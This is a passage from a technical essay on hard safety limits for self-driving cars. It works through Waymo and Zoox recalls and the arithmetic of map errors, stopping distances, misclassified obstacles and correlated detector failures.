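Censi and colleagues suggest that a car could learn some details, such as the minimum clearance from an obstacle, from local driving data. In their view, this could never compromise safety, even if someone tampered with the data, because the safety rules would still rank highest. That argument holds only if the safety rules don't themselves depend on learned values. It also doesn't extend to lower-ranked rules. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, a larger learned clearance can make the car cross a solid line to pass an obstacle it would previously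 have passed within its lane.

Developers' ranking mistakes also reach cars on the road, as in the 2026 recall over construction zones. A December 2025 Waymo recall shows in more detail how one aim can override a traffic rule.

### School buses and recall 25E084

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm that folds out from the side while children get on or off. The rule for other drivers is to stop and stay stopped until the bus withdraws these signals. With U for "until", it is roughly

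G(bus signalling ahead → stopped U signals withdrawn)

A map can't show where cars will have to stop for a school bus, because the place moves with the bus. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the incident that led to the first federal investigation involved a Waymo car that approached a stopped bus from a side street and passed in front of it. Checking a single camera image for flashing lights wouldn't be enough either, because a flashing light is dark for part of each cycle.

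In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's signals were still active. The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and reported no collisions.

The cause was a conflicting aim, as Waymo had also programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the way. In effect, the car used that estimate as permission to go, although only the bus's lights and stop arm could signal permission.

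This feature predates the fault, which according to Waymo appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo doesn't say in the filing whether that prediction was learned. Either way, changing it altered how the cars followed a traffic rule. If fixed code had made the stop a hard limit, a wrong prediction could not have let the car proceed.

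Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. The updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a signalling school bus. The filing describes this as a change of priority, but it is unclear whether fixed code now enforces the stop.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more school bus violations in November, after Waymo had announced its software updates, although some of those cars may not yet have received the fix. The district documented 19 violations in total. In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

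NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA noted that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo's software fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

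The fix may have reduced incidents despite the regulator's finding. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. Most incidents could therefore fall after the fix even if they had become much rarer. But a working hard limit should allow no incidents as long as the car detects the bus and its signals, so the later ones mean that either the limit or the information it relied on failed. NHTSA is still investigating the causes.

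### An officer's signal and recall 26E087

Waymo filed another recall, numbered 26E087, in November 2026 after one of its cars was in a collision at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an officer signalled the car to stop on 8 May 2026, and it stopped at the stop line. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The car entered the junction when the way looked clear and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

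TecnoAndroid concludes that the car had no memory of the signal. The sequence fits that explanation, but the car might instead have remembered the signal and treated it as expired. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo began distributing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

A test of the current scene alone would have allowed the car to go, because no officer was visible and the junction appeared clear. A few lines of fixed code can instead remember the signal:

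```
if an officer signals stop: hold = true
if an officer signals go:   hold = false
if hold: reject every trajectory that enters the junction
```

Losing sight of the officer doesn't change the value of `hold`, so the car stays where it is. In the earlier definition of a bound, the permitted set P(s) depends on everything the layer receives, and s now has to include this record of past signals. The learned policy must not be able to change the record, because it could then release the car from the hold.

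A cell in the cost map can't record who imposed a ban or what would end it, because it holds only a number. Engineers could mark the junction as lethal when the officer signals stop, but the obstacle layer described earlier clears a cell when a laser beam passes through it. The ban could therefore disappear when the car most needs it, as soon as the sensors found the junction empty.

The rule for ending a hold is harder to write. If the officer leaves while a lorry blocks the car's view, the car may wait for a signal that never comes. A 30-second time limit would free the car, but could allow the same collision if the view stayed blocked for longer. The car could ask remote staff to confirm that it may go. Waymo's cars already do this at some traffic lights that have lost power, according to a company post quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school. But the centre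 also discusses the delays that can result when requests outnumber available staff.

The layer also needs a rule for whose signals count. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, asks what happens if someone who isn't a police officer waves the car through a red light, or if an officer sends it onto a motorway where it isn't allowed to drive. A cautious rule would accept a signal to stop from anyone, and a signal to go only from a recognised officer. Pranksters could then hold up the car but not send it into traffic. But a trained model would probably have to recognise the officer, and a mistake could lift a hard limit.

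### How far traffic rules can be invariants

Aurora argues that driving has an advantage over the tasks given to chatbots because clear traffic rules already exist. For example, Aurora makes stopping at red lights an invariant, but its system learns how quickly to slow down after another vehicle cuts in. The company also expects its software to transfer easily between American states because their rules are mostly the same.

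The school-bus recall supports part of this argument. The rule was clear, and a fixed requirement to stay stopped would have prevented the fault Waymo described, as long as the car detected the bus's signals. A learned constraint isn't equivalent to such a rule. In *DRIVE*, Geng and colleagues learned a constraint from recorded driving because some rules were tedious to define by hand, and they report that their planner never violated it. But they measured violations against the learned constraint itself, so the result doesn't show that the constraint matches the law.

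However, Aurora's own example has exceptions. A driver may have to go through a red light or stop at a green one when an officer directs it. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers usually go in order of arrival, so the car has to keep track of which vehicle arrived first. Aurora's post doesn't explain how its invariants handle such exceptions or the conflicts between them, and it gives no test results.

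Rules like these can still be hard limits if the code includes their exceptions and keeps a record of the relevant events. But each exception adds a condition that the layer must detect correctly. For example, the red-light rule needs an exception so that the car can obey a police officer who waves it through, but the car may then run a red light if its perception mistakes someone else for an officer.

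## Hazards and closures the map lacks or misplaces

Correctly written rules can't keep a car out of a hazard that the constraint layer has no record of. A program that looks up a point on the map and finds nothing there could treat the point as clear or as unexplored. Under the closed-world assumption, it treats the point as clear because it assumes that anything the map doesn't show doesn't exist. People read railway timetables the same way, concluding that no train leaves at 10:15 if none is listed.

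Developers can reverse the default by mapping the places where a car may drive and forbidding all others. If the surveyors miss a car park, the car can't use it, which is inconvenient but safe. However, this doesn't help when a road changes after the survey. If workers close a freeway lane, the map still lists it as a place to drive.

Designers of software agents face the same choice. If fixed code blocks an agent from opening a list of sensitive files, the agent can still open any sensitive file created after the list was written. If the code instead allows only listed files, the agent cannot open the new file, but it can still open a listed file into which someone has since pasted a password.

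### How a correct check approves a crash

Let H be the set of hazards that are really on the road, and M the set that the layer has from its map and live detections. Each hazard in M removes the motions that would run into it. If M contains only some of the hazards in H, the layer removes fewer motions, so

P(M) ⊇ P(H)

where P is the permitted set. The extra motions in P(M) are the ones that run into a missing hazard. (This assumes that a map entry only ever forbids motions. Autoware ignores pedestrians behind a mapped fence, so there a fence that someone has taken down is dangerous if it stays in the map.)

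Suppose workers have placed a concrete barrier across a lane just round a bend, 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. The map doesn't show the barrier, and the bend hides it from the sensors. The car needs 60 metres to stop, given the reaction time and braking from the earlier example, so its planned fallback manoeuvre ends ten metres past the face of the barrier. The layer compares every position on that fallback with M, finds no overlap and accepts the plan. The code is correct, and the proof that the car always has a safe fallback is still valid for the street in the map.

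The layer can also stop the policy from avoiding a barrier that is missing from M. A camera-based policy may react to the barrier by proposing to cross the solid line into an empty lane. The layer rejects the crossing and returns a fallback that stays in the lane with the barrier.

Letting the policy overrule the layer would remove the bound, since fixed code can't distinguish a justified swerve from a faulty one. It is safer to let the policy's perception add hazards to M but never delete any. A faulty policy could then make the car stop unnecessarily, but it couldn't enlarge the permitted set.

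### Never mapped, out of date or misplaced

Some hazards never enter the map. Surveyors may have missed a permanent one, such as a low wall, or the hazard may be too short-lived to map, like the crates in the alley or a ladder that has fallen off a van. Better surveying helps only with permanent hazards.

Other entries were right when the surveyors made them and have since gone out of date. Even quick updates leave many of these. Suppose a route consists of 200 stretches of road, each changes once a year on average, and a change takes two days to reach the car. Each stretch is then out of date about 0.55% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the 200 is out of date on a given trip is

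1 − (1 − 2/365)²⁰⁰ ≈ 67%

If updates took an hour, the figure would be about 2%. Most changes are harmless, such as a line repainted in the same place, but the car cannot identify the harmless ones in advance.

A map can also be correct while the car mistakes its own position. Lidar measures distances from the car itself, so a position error doesn't affect hazards that the car detects live. It does shift every wall, lane edge and stop line that the layer takes from the map. If the car is three metres further along the road than it calculates, it begins its fallback 57 metres from a mapped wall instead of 60. It then hits the wall at

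√(2 × 4 × 3) ≈ 4.9 metres per second

unless the sensors detect the wall in time. An error in heading matters more with distance. One degree moves a hazard 60 metres ahead by about a metre, which is enough to put a pole beside the car's path instead of in it.

Engineers can allow for position errors by widening every mapped hazard, but too much widening makes a lane unusable. A car 2.2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 65 centimetres of clearance on each side, so a layer that had to allow for an error of a metre would reject every motion along the lane.

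The error also varies from place to place. In a long, plain tunnel, a lidar scan matches the stored points almost as well a few metres further on, so the car's position along the tunnel is less certain than its position across it. If roadworkers put a temporary wall a metre in front of a mapped one, the map is out of date, and the matching software may also shift the car's calculated position to make the two walls line up.

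### A hazard first seen at 40 metres

Suppose the unmapped barrier comes into view at 40 metres. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 10 metres during its half-second reaction time and has 30 left for braking at 4 metres per second squared. Its speed v′ at the barrier follows from

v′² = 20² − 2 × 4 × 30 = 160

so it hits the barrier at about 12.6 metres per second, or 45 km/h. If the map had shown the barrier, the layer would have started the fallback 20 metres sooner and the car would have stopped.

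| Speed when the barrier comes into view | Distance left for braking | Speed at the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m/s | 32 m | 0 |
| 17 m/s | 31.5 m | 6.1 m/s |
| 18 m/s | 31 m | 8.7 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 12.6 m/s |
| 25 m/s | 27.5 m | 20.1 m/s |
| 30 m/s | 25 m | 26.5 m/s |

At 16 metres per second the car just stops in time, but at 17 it crashes at 6.1 metres per second. Each metre of braking removes a fixed amount from the square of the speed, so the car loses the last few metres per second over a very short distance. If the layer allows a speed that is slightly too high, the car can therefore crash at a speed much greater than the excess.

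### Driving no faster than the sensors can clear

The remedy is to give up the closed-world assumption for the road ahead, and to count as free only the space that the sensors have found to be empty. If that space reaches a distance D, the car must be able to stop within D. Setting the stopping distance equal to D and solving for the speed gives

v_max = √(b²r² + 2bD) − br

where r is the reaction time and b the braking rate. With the same figures as before:

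| Distance cleared | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) |
| 40 m | 16 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 60 m | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| 80 m | 23.4 m/s (84 km/h) |
| 120 m | 29 m/s (105 km/h) |

The last row corresponds to 65 miles per hour, a common speed limit on American freeways. D is the distance at which the car reliably detects the least visible hazard it has to stop for, not the range a lidar maker advertises. A dark tyre on a dark road is much harder to detect than a lorry. If the software waits for several scans to agree before it counts something as an obstacle, r should include that delay, and at 20 metres per second each extra tenth of a second adds two metres to the stopping distance.

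Walls and parked vehicles shorten D further. On a bend of radius R with a wall on the inside, at distance m from the car's path, the car can see about √(8Rm) ahead. If the radius is 100 metres and the wall is three metres away, the car can see 49 metres, which limits its speed to 17.9 metres per second however good its sensors are.

Driving more slowly lengthens the trip and adds some risk from other traffic. In the 40-metre example, the car takes 625 seconds to cover ten kilometres instead of 500. On a freeway, a car that could confirm only 80 metres of clear road ahead would have to drive at 84 km/h while others passed at 105, and lorries would close on it from behind at nearly 6 metres per second.

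Harder braking would recover some of the lost time. If the layer relied on braking at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, the car could approach at 21.6 metres per second with 40 metres cleared. But it would also have to brake that hard for every false detection, and on a wet road it might not be able to. Developers may reasonably decide that some of these drawbacks are too great. They then accept some collisions with unmapped hazards, and should estimate how often these will happen instead of describing the layer as a guarantee.

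Slowing down also doesn't keep a car out of a closed lane that has no obstacle in it. The sensors show such a lane as clear along its full length, so the speed limit for an empty road applies. Cones at the edge appear in a cost map as separate small obstacles. If they stand 12 metres apart and each has a two-metre margin around it, about eight metres of free cells remain between them, which is enough for a car to drive through.

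A row of cones marks the closure, so fixed code would have to work out the boundary from the cones, for example by joining any two less than 15 metres apart and treating the resulting line as a wall. If a lorry knocks one cone away and leaves a 24-metre gap, the wall has an opening. A larger threshold would close the opening, but it could also join cones from different worksites or block an exit that is still in use.

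### The closed-lane events of 2026

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. These cases show kinds of failure that a constraint layer has to handle. Because Waymo doesn't publish its internal design, they don't establish whether its cars have a fixed layer of the kind described earlier, or how different architectures compare.

The events began in Phoenix, with one on 11 April and five on 19 April. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones planned in advance. Waymo doesn't state in the filing whether it had the construction schedule or whether the cars' map showed the closures. It restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including "improved awareness and response to freeway closures".

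On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for active construction. Waymo says the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If a car prioritised wrongly, the closure may well have been in the layer's data but ranked below something else, such as a slow vehicle ahead in the open lane. If a car failed to recognise the zone, the closure was missing from the data, and the layer permitted the motion for the same reason that it permits driving into an unmapped barrier. Waymo doesn't specify how many of the cars had each fault, and the filing's field for the cause is blank.

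Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and its safety board decided on 8 June to conduct a recall. NHTSA (2026) dates the company's report to 12 June. Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 driving systems, all in cars that could use freeways without a driver. The version of the filing that Waymo submitted on 17 June described the remedy only in outline, as improvements to avoid construction zones and detect when the car was inside one.

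According to the more detailed version of 2 July, the new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones and allow more help from remote staff. It began installing the software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

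Slowing down inside a suspected work zone is a sensible precaution because it helps protect road workers even if the car cannot confirm the zone. With the braking figures used above, a car needs 120 metres to stop from 29 metres per second, but only about 36 metres from 15 metres per second.

The remedy did not end the problem. Documents for a further recall, 26E086, list eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes coned off for roadworks, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama, *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*.

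California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) quotes the company linking the stoppage to recent encounters on Highway 101. Waymo suspended driverless freeway trips across the country, and on 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. On 20 November, The Straits Times reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy.

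These figures don't show whether the June software made the cars better or worse at avoiding closures, because they don't include the number of closed lanes the cars correctly avoided in each period, or even the freeway miles they drove. The autumn count also starts on 1 October, which leaves out the first three months after the cars returned to freeways. But the 11 further events in under six weeks show that better recognition, a corrected ranking and better information about planned closures were together not enough to prevent such events.

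### A closure that moves

One of the incidents behind the California ban involved a rolling roadblock, or traffic break, a temporary closure that no map could have contained. Hogan explains that a highway patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass while people clear debris or an accident ahead. According to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake one and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

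Accounts differ on the date of the incident. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* gives 6 November. Rivers places it a day after three taxis entered a construction zone, which would fit 10 November better if those three entries were the three events in the recall documents.

Lidar usually detects open road beside a weaving patrol car, so a rule about safe distances would let the automated car pass as soon as the gap was wide enough. Fixed code could instead draw a line across every lane and both shoulders at the patrol car's rear bumper, and treat it as a wall moving at the patrol car's speed. The ordinary formula for following distance would then keep the automated car behind it. Deciding when to draw the line is difficult, because a patrol car with its lights on may also be hurrying to an accident or parked beside one. That decision probably needs a trained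 model, as does interpreting a police officer's hand signals.

### Treating unknown space as blocked

In a cost map, the speed rule means treating cells with the value 255 (unknown) as impassable and letting only current sensor readings mark a cell as free. A stored map may add obstacles, but cells it shows as empty stay unknown. An unmapped wall then delays the car instead of causing a crash, as long as the sensors don't wrongly report the space as empty.

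Gaps in the sensor data can make this rule unworkable. A lane 3 metres wide and 60 metres long contains 180 cells of one square metre. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning no reading in a given scan, the chance that at least one is unknown is

1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰ ≈ 16%

At ten scans a second, the car would brake for gaps in the data more than once a second. Engineers can keep a cell marked as free for a few scans after its last good reading, which nearly eliminates the problem if the gaps are random. But gaps from wet asphalt or low sun aren't random, and they tend to last. The longer a cell stays marked as free without a new reading, the more the layer relies on the closed-world assumption again.

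Unmapped space can also make a layer too cautious, as the parking area did in Pek and Althoff's tests. Mapping the area would have fixed that case. A developer who treats unknown space as blocked will find many such cases and will be strongly tempted to relax the rule for each one. The rule therefore needs the same protection from routine tuning as any other hard limit.

The layer needs a further assumption to handle hidden moving traffic, because treating an unknown cell as blocked keeps the car out of that cell but doesn't stop a cyclist from riding out of it. Like the speed rule, these assumptions would not have kept a car out of an empty lane behind cones.

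### Detecting map changes from the car

A car can check its map by calculating what its sensors should detect from its current position and comparing this with what they do detect. The pattern of mismatches helps to identify the fault. If one guard rail is missing and everything else matches, the map is probably out of date. If every pole and kerb is half a metre too far left, the car's position estimate is probably wrong. The comparison has to leave out objects that block the view, or a wall hidden behind a parked lorry would count as missing.

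Real changes are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a car passes 1,000 stretches of road in a day, one of which has changed. A detector that catches 90% of changes and raises a false alarm on 1% of unchanged stretches would on average produce 0.9 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so about 8% of the alarms would be real. The car can't stop for all of them, but it can slow down until its sensors show that the road is clear, which adds a few seconds each time.

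An alarm can also warn the rest of the fleet. Of the 24 events in Waymo's two recalls, five took place on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. If the events on each day happened at the same site and far enough apart in time, a warning from the first car each day could have prevented the other 12, half of the total. Neither the June filing nor the press accounts of the November one establish whether they did, so 12 is more an upper limit for those three days than an estimate.

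However, the first car to enter a closure usually has not recognised it, so it cannot report it to the others. Something else has to trigger the shared warning, such as a simpler detector that counts cones on both sides of the car, or a remote operator who looks at the camera images. The operator may well be the better choice for the first car at each site because a second trained model could miss the same unusual layout.

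Fleet updates should also handle additions and deletions differently. A false report of a new barrier delays other cars until someone corrects the map, while a false report that a barrier has gone removes the hazard from every other car's safety layer at once. Developers can therefore let new hazards take effect automatically and require a person to approve each removal.

### Live closure feeds

Road authorities schedule most roadworks, and a feed can send cars the schedule as a list of lanes with start and end times. The constraint layer then bans those lanes during those hours. This would address the Phoenix events most directly, since the zones were planned and the cars missed the signs. It is a useful complement to perception because it doesn't require recognizing cones.

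A feed is still a map, with the same three faults:

- A crew may close a lane that was never in the schedule, after a burst pipe for example.
- An entry may be out of date because work started early or overran. At 65 miles per hour a car covers almost nine kilometres in five minutes, so with a five-minute refresh it could enter a closure that began well after its last update.
- An entry may name the wrong lane, or the car may be wrong about which lane it is in. An error of two metres in the car's position is enough to apply a ban to the lane next to the closed one.

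The software that reads the feed can also make the closed-world assumption. An empty list may mean that there are no closures or that the connection has failed, and a poorly written program treats the road as open in both cases. Each list therefore needs a time stamp, and the layer should stop permitting freeway entry when the latest list is too old. Engineers can also extend each closure by, say, half an hour at each end, which would cover most crews that start early but cause some unnecessary detours.

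The closest evidence on this measure comes from Waymo, and it is weak. The company improved its awareness of closures after April and its identification of planned construction zones in June, but its cars entered closed lanes after both changes. Waymo doesn't describe a feed in its June filing or say whether the later closures were on any schedule. The cars may have entered the lanes because the information was incomplete, or because they had it and something else took priority.

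The three measures fail in different circumstances, so a layer can combine them by banning a lane if any of them indicates a closure, and lifting the ban only when all of them indicate that the lane is open. If the schedule, the signs and the cones each had an independent 5% chance of being missed, a car would miss all three about once in 8,000 closures. The misses are unlikely to be independent, since the same trained model may read both signs and cones, and a hurried crew may skimp on both the signs and the paperwork. A false alarm from any of the three will also keep the car out of an open lane.

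Waymo's current measure is cruder than any of these, but easier to enforce. The company keeps its driverless cars off freeways, so a closure missing from the map no longer matters there. A stored map can reliably show which roads are freeways because that hardly ever changes, whereas lane closures change every night. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, so passengers in those areas now have slower trips. The measure does not address lane closures on ordinary streets, where the cars still drive.

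## Hazards that are detected but misclassified

Even when a car's sensors detect a hazard, the constraint layer can permit the car to drive into it. Before the layer applies its rules, perception software usually gives each object a class, such as pedestrian, pole or plastic bag, and sometimes a number for how much harm a collision would do. If the class or number understates that harm, the layer treats a solid object as something the car is allowed to hit.

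Developers have a good reason to sort objects this way. Steam, wet leaves, tall grass and blowing bags all reflect laser light, and a car that braked hard for each of them would hold up traffic and cause rear-end collisions.

### How a fixed rule inherits a classifier's errors

Suppose the rule is that the car must not hit objects of high severity, where severity runs from 0 to 100 and "high" means 50 or more:

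```
for each object that the trajectory touches:
    if severity(object) >= 50: reject the trajectory
```

The comparison is fixed code, and no output of the policy can change it. But a trained model supplies the severity. With some made-up values:

| Object | True severity | Estimated severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete wall | 95 | 93 | reject |
| Empty plastic bag | 2 | 5 | permit |
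| Plastic bag full of rubble | 70 | 6 | permit |
| Wooden pole | 80 | 20 | permit |

The code works as written in every row, but a crash is still possible in the last two. The permitted set includes the trajectory into the pole, just as it would include a trajectory into a wall missing from the map.

The policy may still avoid the pole by itself. If it steers at a pole once in 10,000 encounters, the severity estimate is too low once in 1,000, and the two errors are independent, they coincide once in ten million encounters. The errors may well not be independent, though. If the policy uses the same perception output as the layer, the low estimate could cause it to steer at the pole.

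Software agents can have the same weakness. A rule against running destructive commands is only as reliable as the model that labels commands as destructive. A ban on all deletions needs no such label, but it stops the agent from deleting its own temporary files.

### The utility pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. It had no passengers and nobody was hurt. In the filing for recall 24E049, which covered 672 driving systems, Waymo states that such a collision could occur when four conditions held together:

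1. The pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. Perception gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was no other object near the pole that the car would have avoided.

If the third and fourth conditions hold, the first two give four cases:

| | Low damage score | High damage score |
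|---|---|---|
| **No hard road edge in the map** | collision possible | car avoids the pole |
| **Hard road edge in the map** | car avoids the pole | car avoids the pole |

Waymo's description implies that either a mapped edge or a high score would have prevented the collision. Under the fourth condition, a dustbin next to the pole might also have prevented it.

The remedy fixed both problems. Waymo updated its maps between the day of the crash and 4 June to add a hard road edge between such poles and the drivable surface. The company says this made the map meet its own specifications, so the missing edge was apparently a mapping mistake. With the edge in place, the car doesn't need the damage score to avoid the pole. Engineers can also check this fix pole by pole, but it doesn't cover poles put up after the survey.

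Waymo installed the software half between 29 May and 3 June. It improved the car's response to poles and similar permanent objects, and it can help where the map is wrong. Waymo doesn't say whether the update raised the scores, lowered the score at which the car reacts, or made the car avoid poles regardless of score. The last change would make the severity estimate irrelevant for poles, but the car would still have to recognise them.

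### Chains and gates

A year later, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 driving systems that could collide with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven such events between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more between February and December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury.

NHTSA wrote to the company in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several of the incidents under investigation involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". But an object that is obvious to a person can produce few lidar returns. Suppose the laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, or about ten centimetres apart at 30 metres. A level chain one centimetre thick can then lie between two beams in most scans, while a sagging one may return a few scattered points. Software that discards small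 clusters as noise would discard those points too.

A gate can be open by day and shut at night. A map can mark where the gate is, but the car has to detect whether it is closed.

Waymo attributes the collisions to how the car detected the object or how it responded to the detection, but doesn't say how many of the 16 events involved each. It says the software it released on 7 November 2024 significantly reduced the likelihood of these collisions. The last reported collision was on 11 December, but Waymo didn't finish updating the fleet until 26 December, so that car may still have had the old software.

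NHTSA closed its investigation after 14 months, according to *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell that cites the pole and gate recalls as Waymo's response. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* puts the final count at 367 reports, 109 of them crashes and one with an injury. Those totals cover every kind of unexpected behaviour NHTSA examined, so they don't show how often hazards were misclassified.

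### Flood water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove into it. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the flood swept the car away, but dates the event a day later. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems.

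As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain from the day of the event. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This did not change how a car decides what to do when it reaches water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it submitted the filing in May.

The three recalls involve different errors, and fixed code can correct only one of them:

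| Recall | Error | What a hard limit could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 25E034: chains and gates | wrong class, at least in part | nothing, if the software doesn't count the object as a barrier |
| 24E049: utility pole | wrong severity | nothing, if the limit depends on the damage score |
| 26E026: flood water | wrong response | it could have required a stop |

In the flood, the car had the information it needed but responded too weakly. A penalty could cause this, because a planner that weighs a possible hazard against progress may drive through slowly. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so it is unclear whether a penalty was responsible here.

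Slowing down was still a sensible first step because it gives the car more time to examine the water, as it would a suspected work zone. A hard limit could let the car approach slowly but require it to stop before the water's edge unless it has established that the water is shallow.

### What a small miss rate means for a fleet

Suppose perception gives a solid object a harmless class or score once in 1,000 encounters, and a fleet has 1,000 such encounters a day. The expected number of misses is

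1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 a day

A Waymo spokesperson told FOX 7 Austin that the company provides over half a million trips a week, or about 71,000 a day. If its cars encountered such a hazard on one in every 71 trips, they would have about 1,000 encounters a day, and a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time would misclassify about 365 a year. Most of these errors would not end in a crash, because the object also has to be in the car's path, as it was in Phoenix.

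A second detector helps a great deal if it fails independently. Assume it has the same miss rate and the car brakes if either detector reports the object. Both then miss the same object once in

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 encounters

or about once in 2.7 years. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that also makes the other one miss. If p is the miss rate of each detector and β is the shared fraction, the chance that both miss is

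βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 1 in 10,000

The fleet would then have a joint miss about every ten days. The first term is more than 100 times the second, so the shared causes account for nearly all the joint misses.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both detectors miss | At 1,000 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | every 2.7 years |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | every 3 months |
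| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | every 10 days |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | every 2 days |

Adding a third detector hardly improves the results in the last three rows if the same causes affect it too. Finding what the detectors have in common is more useful.

Weather and smoke can hide hazards from a car's sensors. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty robotaxi that met heavy smoke on 20 June 2026. The smoke hid a fire scene that had no cones around it, and the car drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away. Heavy smoke can degrade camera images and laser returns at the same time, so a car that used those two as its independent detectors could lose both.

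Detectors can also fail for the same reason in clear weather. Two networks trained on the same labelled images may both have learned to classify a certain kind of gate as a roadside fence. In the Phoenix crash, the map and the damage score were both wrong about the same pole. Poles rarely stand in the drivable part of an alley, which may have made this one harder for both the mapping process and the perception software to handle correctly, though one crash can't establish that.

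### Banning any solid object

A layer can avoid relying on the classifier by forbidding the car to drive into any solid object, whatever its class. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for an experimental vehicle in Munich. The system has its own low-mounted lidar and a small computer, and it can brake the car. The main driving software sends it the planned path, and the system works out the area the car's body will sweep along that path within the car's reaction and braking distance.

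The system discards laser returns from outside this area and groups the rest into objects by how close together they are. It brakes if an object stays in the area for several scans, or immediately if the object is already close and blocks enough of the way. Once it has tracked the object's motion, it can also brake for a predicted collision. It doesn't need to identify the object at any step.

Pan and colleagues simulated turns with a stationary obstacle at the outer edge of the car's path and compared three shapes for the monitored area. Only their own shape both detected the obstacle in every trial and prevented every collision. A parallelogram detected it too late, and a strip often missed it. Their system still takes its path from the main software, so it has the same weakness as the simulated guard described earlier if the car steers off that path.

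That guard also has a radar channel that ignores object class. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues credit this channel with stopping the car in front of a painted wall that the network interpreted as open road. However, the share of routes with minimum-speed infractions rose from 72.3% to 92.0%.

A rule against driving into solid objects would probably have prevented the Phoenix collision, since a car pulling over at 2 metres per second can stop in about 1.5 metres. A needless stop at that speed does little harm. The rule should also work for gates, and for chains if enough of the laser beams hit them. It would not have stopped the car at the flood, because water lies flat and would not register as a solid obstacle.

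At higher speeds, false alarms become harder to accept. *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots* (2026) tests a collision alarm that tracks points in a camera image and estimates when they will reach the robot. Of 40,104 frames with no collision less than a second away, it raised a false alarm in 190, or 0.47%. Real threats were so rare that only 185 of its 375 alarms were correct. At ten frames a second, this rate would produce a false alarm about every 21 seconds on average, although in practice they would come in clusters.

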